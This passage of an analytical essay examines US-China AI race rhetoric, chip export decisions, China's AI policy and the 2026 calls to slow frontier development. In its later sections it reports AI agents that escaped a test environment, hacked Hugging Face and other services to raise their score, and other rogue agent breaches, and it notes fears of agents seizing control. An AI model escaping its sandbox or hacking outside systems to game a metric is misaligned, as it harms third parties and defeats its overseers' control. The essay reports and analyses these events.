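
Race language could still justify taking less care. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to put AI into a range of military systems. Arbel and Tokson quote his view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was racing in the strict sense, because he accepted a danger he would presumably have avoided without a rival. He argued that speed wins wars, and that argument would work equally well for someone who expected AI to improve slowly.

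### Selling chips to China

The two definitions of winning lead to opposite conclusions about selling advanced chips to China. Each sale makes the US more likely to lose if the first country with AGI will dominate the rest, but slightly helps the US win if winning means that the world runs on American technology.

The table compares the main decisions using the official score, described earlier, for a chip's computing power. The limit in the 2022 controls was 4,800.

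| Date | Administration | Decision | Score of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden | Bans the A100 and H100 | 4,992 and about 15,800 |
| October 2023 | Biden | Bans the modified A800 and H800, after which Nvidia designs the weaker H20 | About 2,400 (H20) |
| April 2025 | Trump | Requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales | About 2,400 |
| July and August 2025 | Trump | Lets H20 sales resume and asks for 15% of the revenue | About 2,400 |
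| December 2025 | Trump | Allows the H200 for approved customers, for a 25% share | About 15,800 |

The decision on the H20 attracted a lot of criticism, but it only restored sales that Biden's officials had allowed. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". In May 2025 the administration had also scrapped Biden's framework for limiting AI chip sales worldwide, just before it was due to take effect.

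Allowing the H200 was a much bigger change. The chip scores more than three times the 2022 limit and has the same computing power as the H100, with more memory. By then, American companies were installing Nvidia's B200, which scores about 36,000. The best Nvidia chip China could legally buy therefore went from about 7% of the B200's score to about 44%.

Doubts about AGI are consistent with this change of policy but do not fully explain it. Sacks and Krishnan held their posts both in April 2025, when the administration stopped H20 sales, and in July, when it allowed them again. Nothing suggests that their views on AGI changed in between. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump a few days before the reversal, and Lutnick connected the reversal with a trade deal over Chinese magnets.

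People can also want strict controls on chip exports without expecting AGI. IT Brief New Zealand reports a debate at Johns Hopkins University in which Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund defended the controls as a way to keep an advantage in computing power. She quoted the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek, who had said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) reports that the Democratic senator Chris Coons argued in May 2026 against letting China have Nvidia's most advanced chips.

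Advisers who expected AGI within a few years would probably have persuaded Trump to refuse H200 sales to China (perhaps a 65% chance). He might still have approved them, because he likes trade deals and the government was getting a quarter of the revenue.

It is also doubtful that chip sales could have made China dependent on American technology. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that the Chinese government summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over suspected security flaws in its chips, which the company denied. The university expected China to push harder for self-sufficiency.

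### Who promoted the China race story

Companies had used race language for years, so Trump's advisers did not need to borrow it from safety researchers. *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) traces the history of this language from 2017 to 2025. One of the co-authors used the paper's findings in Transformer's article on how Silicon Valley persuaded Washington to back the race. The evidence comes mainly from public material, such as congressional testimony, newspaper advertisements, white papers and companies' submissions to government, and falls into three partly overlapping periods.

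| Period | Who promoted the story | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2020 | Defence contractors, Pentagon leaders, Facebook, OpenAI | Military contracts, public money, lighter rules for technology companies |
| 2021 to 2024 | Eric Schmidt and his commission, CSET, RAND, Anthropic, military suppliers | Chip controls, research funding, more Pentagon spending on AI |
| 2024 to 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia, Trump's advisers | Fewer safety rules, faster construction, chip exports |

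American fears began with the AI plan that China published in 2017. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon described the contest as at least as important as the space race. Booz Allen is a defence contractor, so it stood to gain if the government agreed.

Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument in April 2018, when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had harvested Facebook users' data. He told them that Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat". If Congress restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, he said, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones. In his notes, which a photographer captured, the suggested answer to a question about breaking up Facebook was that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies.

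The notes are better evidence than the testimony because Zuckerberg did not mean the public to see them. They show that Facebook had prepared the China argument as a defence against antitrust law, which is unrelated to superintelligence. The AI Now Institute found in 2023 that companies and security officials were citing the race to oppose competition and privacy rules and to ask for government support.

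In 2017, Altman cited a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" in an appeal to intelligence officials. This is the main early example that did rely on the researchers' ideas. OpenAI was less than two years old, and Altman was already using the prospect of AGI to raise money in Washington.

Military suppliers made simpler arguments. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that whichever country integrates new technology into warfare fastest wins. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

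In the second period, people close to safety researchers did more of the promoting. Axios reporters, quoted by Transformer, said Biden's senior officials brought every private conversation back to China and wanted to stop it from "beating us to the AI punch". By then some of these officials were worried about AGI.

Company representatives also told this story in Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that they connected light regulation with American values and that several senators then adopted the argument. For example, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI rather than of the technology itself.

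The campaign that Andreessen Horowitz backed against SB 1047, California's bill on safety testing, used the idea of a race with China against safety researchers. Many of them supported the bill, and an AI safety organisation had co-sponsored it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but his stated objection was that it covered only the largest models and could give people a false sense of security. The China argument may have helped to create opposition, but there is no good evidence that it decided the result.

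Companies then spent money on elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised more than $100 million and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta created two super PACs and funded a group that warned in advertisements that state laws would help China. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, including in its request for looser copyright rules.

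Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and narrow interests exaggerated foreign threats. Safety-minded companies are open to a similar suspicion. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire accuses Anthropic of using real geopolitical risks to justify rules that would protect its market position.

*When the Chips Are Down* gives a convincing account of who told the story of an AI race and what they stood to gain. It is harder to say how much the story helped them get it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But in 2025, when companies and the White House cited the race to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

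Ó hÉigeartaigh has criticized the race narrative more persistently than almost anyone, yet much of this history concerns companies selling products or resisting regulation. These companies would have wanted the same things even if Bostrom had never written about superintelligence, and China's 2017 plan gave them a suitable rival.

### Whether the race makes sense without AGI

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, describes how the race story leads to a policy he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", which rests on the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He argues that this policy makes sense only if three assumptions hold.

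The first assumption is that a lead lasts. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. These percentages compare scores, and models with similar scores can still be several months apart. But a lead of several months is hardly permanent, so his conclusion still holds.

The second is that regulation slows innovation substantially. Abiri thinks good rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, as environmental standards helped create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. He acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation. It is therefore fairly weak evidence about rules that would make an AI company wait before releasing a model.

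The third is that moving faster without safeguards makes a country safer overall. Abiri expects deregulation to worsen cyberattacks and disinformation first, then to put biological weapons within reach of more people, and eventually to produce AGI its developers cannot control. For the last of these he cites Bostrom and *AI 2027*. So one of the main arguments against deregulating to win the race comes from the literature that critics accuse of encouraging it.

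In Lawfare, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson criticize the race metaphor. They argue that military competition, unlike a race, goes on indefinitely unless one side conquers or permanently disables the other, and that officials who intend to do either should tell the public.

They also argue that the leader's discoveries help its rivals advance. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic says three Chinese companies did this using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

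Some technologies spread much less easily. Arbel and Tokson accept that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines, where success depends on factories and practical skill. This exception undermines the case for selling H200 chips, because if ideas spread anyway, chips are among the few advantages that the United States can withhold.

The two professors recognize that AI able to improve itself could, in principle, give its owner a lasting lead. They doubt it would, because larger models have brought diminishing returns and progress may run into shortages of hardware and electricity. Their case for doubt would need to be stronger now that AI does so much of the research, but the logic of their argument still holds. Sacks and Krishnan rejected the best reason for thinking that somebody could win the race for good. Without it, they still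 had a respectable case for helping American companies compete, but a much weaker one for treating safety rules as a threat to national survival.

### The return of oversight in 2026

The administration continued to oppose most AI regulation in early 2026. According to crypto.news' *David Sacks ends czar term and joins White House tech council*, a framework published on 20 March called for light national rules instead of separate state laws. Sacks gave up his post around then and became co-chair of an advisory council. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Krishnan planned to leave by the end of the month.

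By May, officials had drafted an order asking companies to show the government their most advanced models before release. They were worried about cyberattacks, especially about Mythos, an Anthropic model that the public could not yet use. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. He said he disliked parts of the text and did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, as Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026) reports.

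The postponed signing of the AI executive order looks like a case of race language blocking oversight without any appeal to AGI, but scheduling may also explain it. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) mentions that several technology chief executives could not attend the ceremony, and Trump signed an order only twelve days later, on 2 June.

In *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, Cameron (2026) reports that the order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the review is voluntary and gives officials no power to block a release.

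Even a compulsory review of this kind would have reduced the lead only slightly. An analyst quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* says that people used to estimate that China's best models were about seven months behind. If companies had to hold every American model for 30 days before release, the lead in released products would fall to about six months. The delays would not add up from one model to the next, because companies would keep developing the next model during the review.

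The administration then went much further with Anthropic. Within two weeks of the order, Commerce Secretary Lutnick imposed export controls on the company, and it took down its Fable and Mythos models. Axios describes the controls as effectively a licensing regime that could spread to other laboratories. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting requirements as a burden on the industry, but Lutnick was now deciding whether a company could offer its best models at all.

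Officials finished the voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities by its deadline of 1 August. Rogue AI agents had breached companies' systems a few weeks earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report that the White House plans to exempt these models, a detail that emerged after it met with leading technology companies.

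Most of the framework is still secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wants the framework published, partly because large companies have seen it while open-source developers mostly have not. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the framework includes tests for self-improvement or deception. Such tests would be a clear sign of safety researchers' influence.

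Public information suggests that officials responded to abilities they could see, much as Google's managers had responded to ChatGPT. They did not have to believe AGI was near to worry about a model that could break into banks. But safety researchers had helped build what the officials relied on. The Commerce Department office that handles model testing began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Anthropic, whose founders feared advanced AI, had kept Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability. Without that office and Anthropic's decision, the government might have learned of the danger later, perhaps from an attack.

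### How far the comparison holds

Race language survived when officials who doubted that AGI was near took charge, which suggests that it didn't depend on expecting AGI. This supports the argument that commerce was already driving the race. But the language could also have survived if it came from researchers, because politicians often keep a useful slogan after forgetting its origin. Suppose it had a 95% chance of surviving if commerce and state rivalry were enough to sustain it, and a 45% chance if it had originally depended on researchers' framing. Someone who initially considered the two explanations equally likely should then put the first at about 68%. These numbers are invented, but the evidence is probably about that strong.

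Contractors, Zuckerberg and Pentagon leaders were talking about a race with China between 2017 and 2019, several years before ideas about decisive advantage became popular in Washington. There is perhaps a 90% chance that an American administration would have said in 2025 that it was in an AI race with China, even if nobody had written about an intelligence explosion.

Not everyone in the administration was a sceptic. Jacob Helberg, who had argued for the AGI Manhattan Project in 2024, became an under secretary of state. Vice President Vance had read *AI 2027* and worried publicly about coming second to China. The sceptics had the most influence on chips and regulation, but Helberg or Vance may have had more influence on talk of a race.

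Sacks and Krishnan also differed from Biden's advisers in ways unrelated to AGI. They came from venture capital, and Sacks had invested in several of the companies that wanted lighter rules. Someone with this background might have favoured exports and deregulation even if they expected AGI soon, so comparing the two administrations probably overstates the effect of beliefs about AGI.

The framing's effect on government seems to have been fragile. Biden's officials banned sales of the best AI chips to China one or two years earlier than they probably would have without the network of people around CSET. Three years later, their successors allowed China to buy a chip as powerful as the best one originally banned. In the meantime, though, China had gone without that chip, and Nvidia had moved on to better ones.

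The record of these officials cannot show how companies would have behaved without the framing, because two of the companies involved were founded by people who feared superintelligence. OpenAI was lobbying for the Action Plan, and Anthropic had built the model that alarmed the White House. Without that fear, probably neither company would have existed in the same form.

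## China's AI policy and rivalry over a general-purpose technology

Americans who talk of an AI race usually name China as the other competitor, whether or not they expect AGI soon. China's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use across the economy. If its leaders believed that the first country with AGI would dominate the rest, they would probably organize policy around getting there first. These plans still make China a rival of the United States, because a richer and better-armed China would have more influence over other countries.

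### How countries compete without a final winner

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies and go to the country that spreads them most widely, often decades after their invention. His account differs from the common assumption that a country rises by inventing an important technology first and dominating the new industry that follows.

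Before the First World War, for example, German companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding gives much of the credit to the spread of machine tools through American factories and to colleges that trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake them because its companies led in memory chips and consumer electronics. It didn't, and Ding thinks one reason was that American universities trained more of the software engineers needed to use computers in other industries.

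A country that invents a technology can fall behind a rival that adopts it faster. Suppose, for illustration, that the inventor brings the technology into another 2% of its economy each year, while the rival starts three years later but adds 4% a year. Both reach 12% in year six, and by year 15 the rival has reached 48% and the inventor 30%. If the technology raises output by a quarter wherever people use it, the rival's economy has gained 12% and the inventor's 7.5%. The inventor is still better off than before, and could speed up its adoption.

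This reasoning fails if an intelligence explosion happens during the three-year head start. The inventor's AI might then be so far ahead that the rival would be spreading an obsolete version. AI agents might also install themselves in offices and factories much faster than people rewired workshops for electricity. Ding's cases are good evidence about technologies that people had to learn to use, but weaker evidence about AI, which does some of the learning itself.

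Ding worked on Chinese AI policy at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, which published his report *Deciphering China's AI Dream* in 2018. So the academic circle that critics blame for the idea of decisive advantage also supported a leading advocate of the alternative.

### What Chinese officials have written

China's State Council, its cabinet, published the "New Generation AI Development Plan" in July 2017. The plan's goals were to build China's "first-mover advantage" in AI and make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. American readers had some reason to think China was announcing a race.

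But the economic targets fit Ding's theory better. Officials wanted the core AI industry to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time) by 2030, and related industries more than 10 trillion. They expected most of the benefit to come from other industries using AI.

Safety researchers' framing may have influenced the 2017 plan indirectly, through DeepMind. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee called these wins China's "Sputnik moment". If the safety community helped DeepMind start earlier, it also helped make those wins happen sooner. But Chinese officials had already included AI in their 2015 Internet+ plan, so AlphaGo probably made them more ambitious rather than giving them the idea.

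The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 is more clearly about adoption. The State Council aimed for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The United States could meet the same targets without making them harder for China to meet. Transformer notes that the initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population.

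In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, officials promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this wording cautious, and it is vaguer than a target of 90%. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may just mean a model with many uses. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the "steam engine, electricity and the internet" in the state newspaper People's Daily.

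China's public plans could omit a secret programme. But a serious attempt to build AGI with today's methods would need an enormous number of chips in a few places, and Transformer reports no concerted government move to centralize computing power. The evidence against a Chinese crash programme therefore goes beyond its absence from official documents.

### What Chinese companies spend

Chinese companies have spent far less than American ones. Zhipu AI, whose head says he wants to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, including its IPO. Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. Amazon's capital spending in 2025 alone was two and a half times that.

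Export controls prevented Chinese companies from buying the best chips, so these figures do not simply reflect a lack of interest in AGI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. She thinks China is better placed to spread AI through its industries, where it has plenty of specialized data and mid-level talent.

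China's leaders evidently regard dependence on foreign chips as an urgent problem, but they have not spent as if permanent domination through AI were a few years away. In 2024 the government set up a third national fund for the chip industry with 344 billion yuan, about $48 billion. A national AI fund followed in January 2025 with only 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. China could afford much more, since 1% of its annual output is nearly $200 billion.

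### Signs of interest in superintelligence

Several heads of Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has called it his company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was now certain and only a starting point, and that the final aim was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge such evidence by citing an NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

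Wu's speech is good evidence that the idea of recursive self-improvement has reached Chinese corporate leaders. Like similar speeches in California, it is weaker evidence of what the speaker believes, because he had something to sell. Wu was promoting Alibaba's cloud business, and the company's shares rose sharply that day.

Some people close to the state have also called for a national effort. In March 2023 Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, urged China's main political advisory body to give AGI the same importance as "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that built China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. An American commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI 20 months later. But Zhu doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world, so his programme would be quite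 different from OpenAI's.

The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, said in April 2023 that China should attach importance to developing general AI and to preventing its risks. ChatGPT had come out five months earlier. American products have probably done more to interest Chinese leaders in general AI than American essays have.

Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game* that the AI race between China and the United States does have a finish line. He thinks most countries can benefit from AI without building the best models, but that for these two the race is "genuinely first-past-the-post" because superior models, computing power and talent are key to global hegemony.

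Späth's own evidence partly undermines this claim. He describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which free models catch up with the best ones within months, so being first brings only a short advantage unless companies learn to protect their work. He also reports tests in which 20 Americans with an AI targeting system matched a 2,000-person team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The military gain is enormous, but it came from building AI into an army's work, as one would expect from Ding's theory.

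Governments' use of the word "superintelligence" has also become a poor guide to what they believe. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" to mean the same thing. China's State Council called the talks an "AI Dialogue". A count of official mentions of superintelligence that autumn would therefore have risen sharply without any change in what officials believed.

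### The argument that the story could make itself true

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues argued that China does not seem to be racing to superintelligence but "may feel compelled to do so" if the race narrative takes hold. They see no secrecy or technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race. They also take America's looser chip controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing either. On this view, both governments could still avoid the race that many Americans believe has started.

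The two-player game from the start of the debate shows how this could happen. If its rival is racing, a country scores 2 by racing too. If it holds back, it scores 0 when coming second means domination and 2.5 when it can recover. Suppose Chinese officials are sure that the United States is racing and put the chance of domination at p. Holding back then scores 2.5 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than 2 once p exceeds 20%. If the scores are roughly right, American researchers would only have to convince Chinese officials that there is more than a one-in-five chance that the first AGI brings dominance.

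For this to work, the officials would have to believe that AGI might bring dominance and that the United States is racing for it. Critics trace only the first claim to safety researchers. The second could come from any American official who talks of winning, including those who think AGI is far away. Selling China powerful chips makes the second claim harder to believe.

Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This makes them less likely to attack a rival's AI programme, but also less likely to guard against AI that escapes control. If researchers' warnings persuade an official to take the idea seriously, that official might want to speed up AI development, or might want stricter safety rules.

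One Chinese official document suggests that the warning about losing control of AI has reached policymakers there. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which lists the risk that future AI could acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. These are recognizably safety researchers' ideas, and the committee used them as a reason for caution. No public Chinese plan adopts as clearly the claim that the first country with AGI will dominate the others.

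Rendall and colleagues think the two countries could do safety research together even if a treaty to limit AI proved impossible. This would make it more likely that whoever built superintelligence first knew how to align it. A Chinese government that felt compelled to race would probably be less willing to share such work.

### How people in China have reacted

The best testimony that American rhetoric has affected China is about its effect on safety advocates there. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, just as the White House released its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that one Chinese participant had pointed to the plan's first line, about a race for "global dominance", and said it made things very hard for people in China who were advocating safety guardrails.

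This is only one person's remark, reported second-hand, but it is believable. Burdensome rules are harder to argue for if colleagues can reply that the Americans are trying to dominate the world. But the advisers behind the Action Plan did not believe AGI was near, so it is hard to put most of the blame for its first line on safety researchers. China's public diplomacy also stayed cooperative. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI.

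An American official's remark also changed a Chinese decision about chips that summer. The Financial Times reported in August that some Chinese leaders felt insulted by Commerce Secretary Lutnick's remark about getting developers "addicted" to American technology, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip.

The administration was loosening controls, so tighter controls cannot explain this reaction. Chinese officials had other motives, including suspicions about the chip's security and a wish to help Chinese chipmakers. But their reaction left Chinese companies with less computing power for the time being. A government that feared losing a short race to AGI would probably not have turned away useful chips.

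In September 2026 China's commerce ministry sharply criticized an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and tighter limits on chip sales to China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes the ministry as calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The Cold War reference is the headline's summary and does not appear in the quoted statement.

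The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, published related complaints from three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei accepted that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation, yet wanted to use restrictions to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with free Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

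Liu was describing securitization, and his argument closely resembles the one made by Western critics of the framing. But the ministry's complaint about hegemony makes most sense as a reply to the proposed limits on chips, which would harm China even if Amodei had never mentioned superintelligence. A state newspaper's choice of experts is also weak evidence of what officials think in private.

### The Trump-Xi meetings of 2026

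Less than two weeks after the ministry's statement, the two governments agreed to talk about AI. Trump and Xi had already discussed the subject in Beijing in May. Fudan University (2026) wrote that the May meeting had brought AI into "a more pragmatic framework", while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels for dialogue uncertain.

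At their September meeting in Washington, China and the United States agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits, hold another round of talks in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

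Trump and Xi still disagreed about AI rules when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a friendly meeting overshadowed by new American restrictions on AI chips.

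These talks suggest that years of race language had not made cooperation impossible, but they are much weaker evidence that nobody is racing. Rivals can want to avoid accidents and still try to outbuild each other. When Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the Soviet Union had roughly 4,000 nuclear warheads, and by 1986 it had about 40,000. Neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to slow AI development.

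### Separating words from export controls

Export controls affect China whatever Americans say about AI. A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip must find another, use fewer or make its own, whether or not its managers have heard of decisive advantage. Comparing periods in which American rhetoric and the controls changed in different ways gives some idea of which mattered more.

| Period | American talk about AI | Controls on chips | Some Chinese actions |
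|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to September 2022 | A race with China, with little mention of AGI | Aimed at particular companies | A national AI plan and a second state chip fund |
| October 2022 to 2024 | Growing fear that the first country with AGI would dominate | A nationwide ban on the best chips | Limits on mineral exports and a third chip fund |
| July to December 2025 | "Global dominance" through technology sales | Looser | Targets for adopting AI, and advice against buying some Nvidia chips |
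| September to November 2026 | Warnings about superintelligence and calls to slow down | New restrictions | An AI dialogue and an incident channel |

Chinese officials' most concrete countermeasures have followed American export controls. On 19 November 2024, an American commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, and China announced no comparable programme. On 2 December, the Biden administration tightened its chip controls again, and the next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The comparison is imperfect because a ministry can ban exports in a day, while an AGI programme would take years and might be secret. Congress had also not adopted the commission's recommendation.

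Chinese officials who see the United States give up billions of dollars in chip sales through export controls may conclude that it considers AI decisive, and they might find this more convincing than a speech. Safety researchers' framing may therefore have reached China partly through the controls, since people from the safety community's network probably brought the nationwide chip ban forward by a year or two.

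The ban may also have discouraged the kind of race Americans fear. Chinese developers with too few chips had good reason to work on efficiency and everyday uses instead of ever-larger models. If so, some of China's apparent lack of interest in racing to AGI comes from the ban, and it could fade as Chinese companies make better chips.

If Americans had imposed the same controls but said nothing about AGI or lasting dominance, there is perhaps a 10% chance that Chinese AI policy would have been substantially different by the end of 2026. Without the nationwide chip ban, there is perhaps a 70% chance that China's chip policy and its companies' AI spending would have been substantially different. Both figures are judgements, and the first would rise considerably if private records showed Chinese leaders citing American forecasts of superintelligence as a reason to hurry.

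## The calls to slow AI development in September 2026

In September 2026, China's commerce ministry attacked an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, objecting mainly to tighter limits on chip sales. American readers paid more attention to his central argument, that recursive self-improvement was a reason to slow down. Critics blame the race partly on that same idea. The heads of rival companies agreed with Amodei within a day, so the following months are a good test of how far such warnings can restrain a race.

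### The summer before the essay

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without much human oversight.

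In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Because each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

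Many of the signatories were taking part in the race themselves, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman said OpenAI had helped to write the statement. Some signatories used arguments from both sides of the dispute about framing. Laura Weidinger of Google compared AI to electricity, the standard example of a general-purpose technology, but also warned against "a mindless race". Axios reports that Alex Zhao of OpenAI compared the race to the Manhattan Project and feared that governments afraid of falling behind would tolerate catastrophic risks. Critics of the researchers have been making much the same argument.

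On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked other companies. During a test of their hacking ability, the agents escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to raise their score. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

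OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in its newest models' reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites the attack and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking as reasons for taking more care. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

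Anthropic said at the time that it didn't need to slow down. Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had also paused some advanced training because of rogue agents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

OpenAI's research did not slow much during its pause. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. AI agents were doing more of the work, and smaller training runs had continued. A company can therefore stop its most dangerous training and still make progress towards automating research.

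In early September, the warnings became much louder. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously (quoted in Willison, 2026). But he also thought the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly was to defend against other people's AI. An official who heard only this point could use it to justify racing.

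Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Their posts spread widely on social media.

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Altman had also told his staff OpenAI might slow down if its competitors did. Amodei published his essay the next day, so Altman didn't need it to persuade him. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A company in that position loses less by slowing its training, because it can use some of the freed chips to serve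 customers.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over much of the internet.

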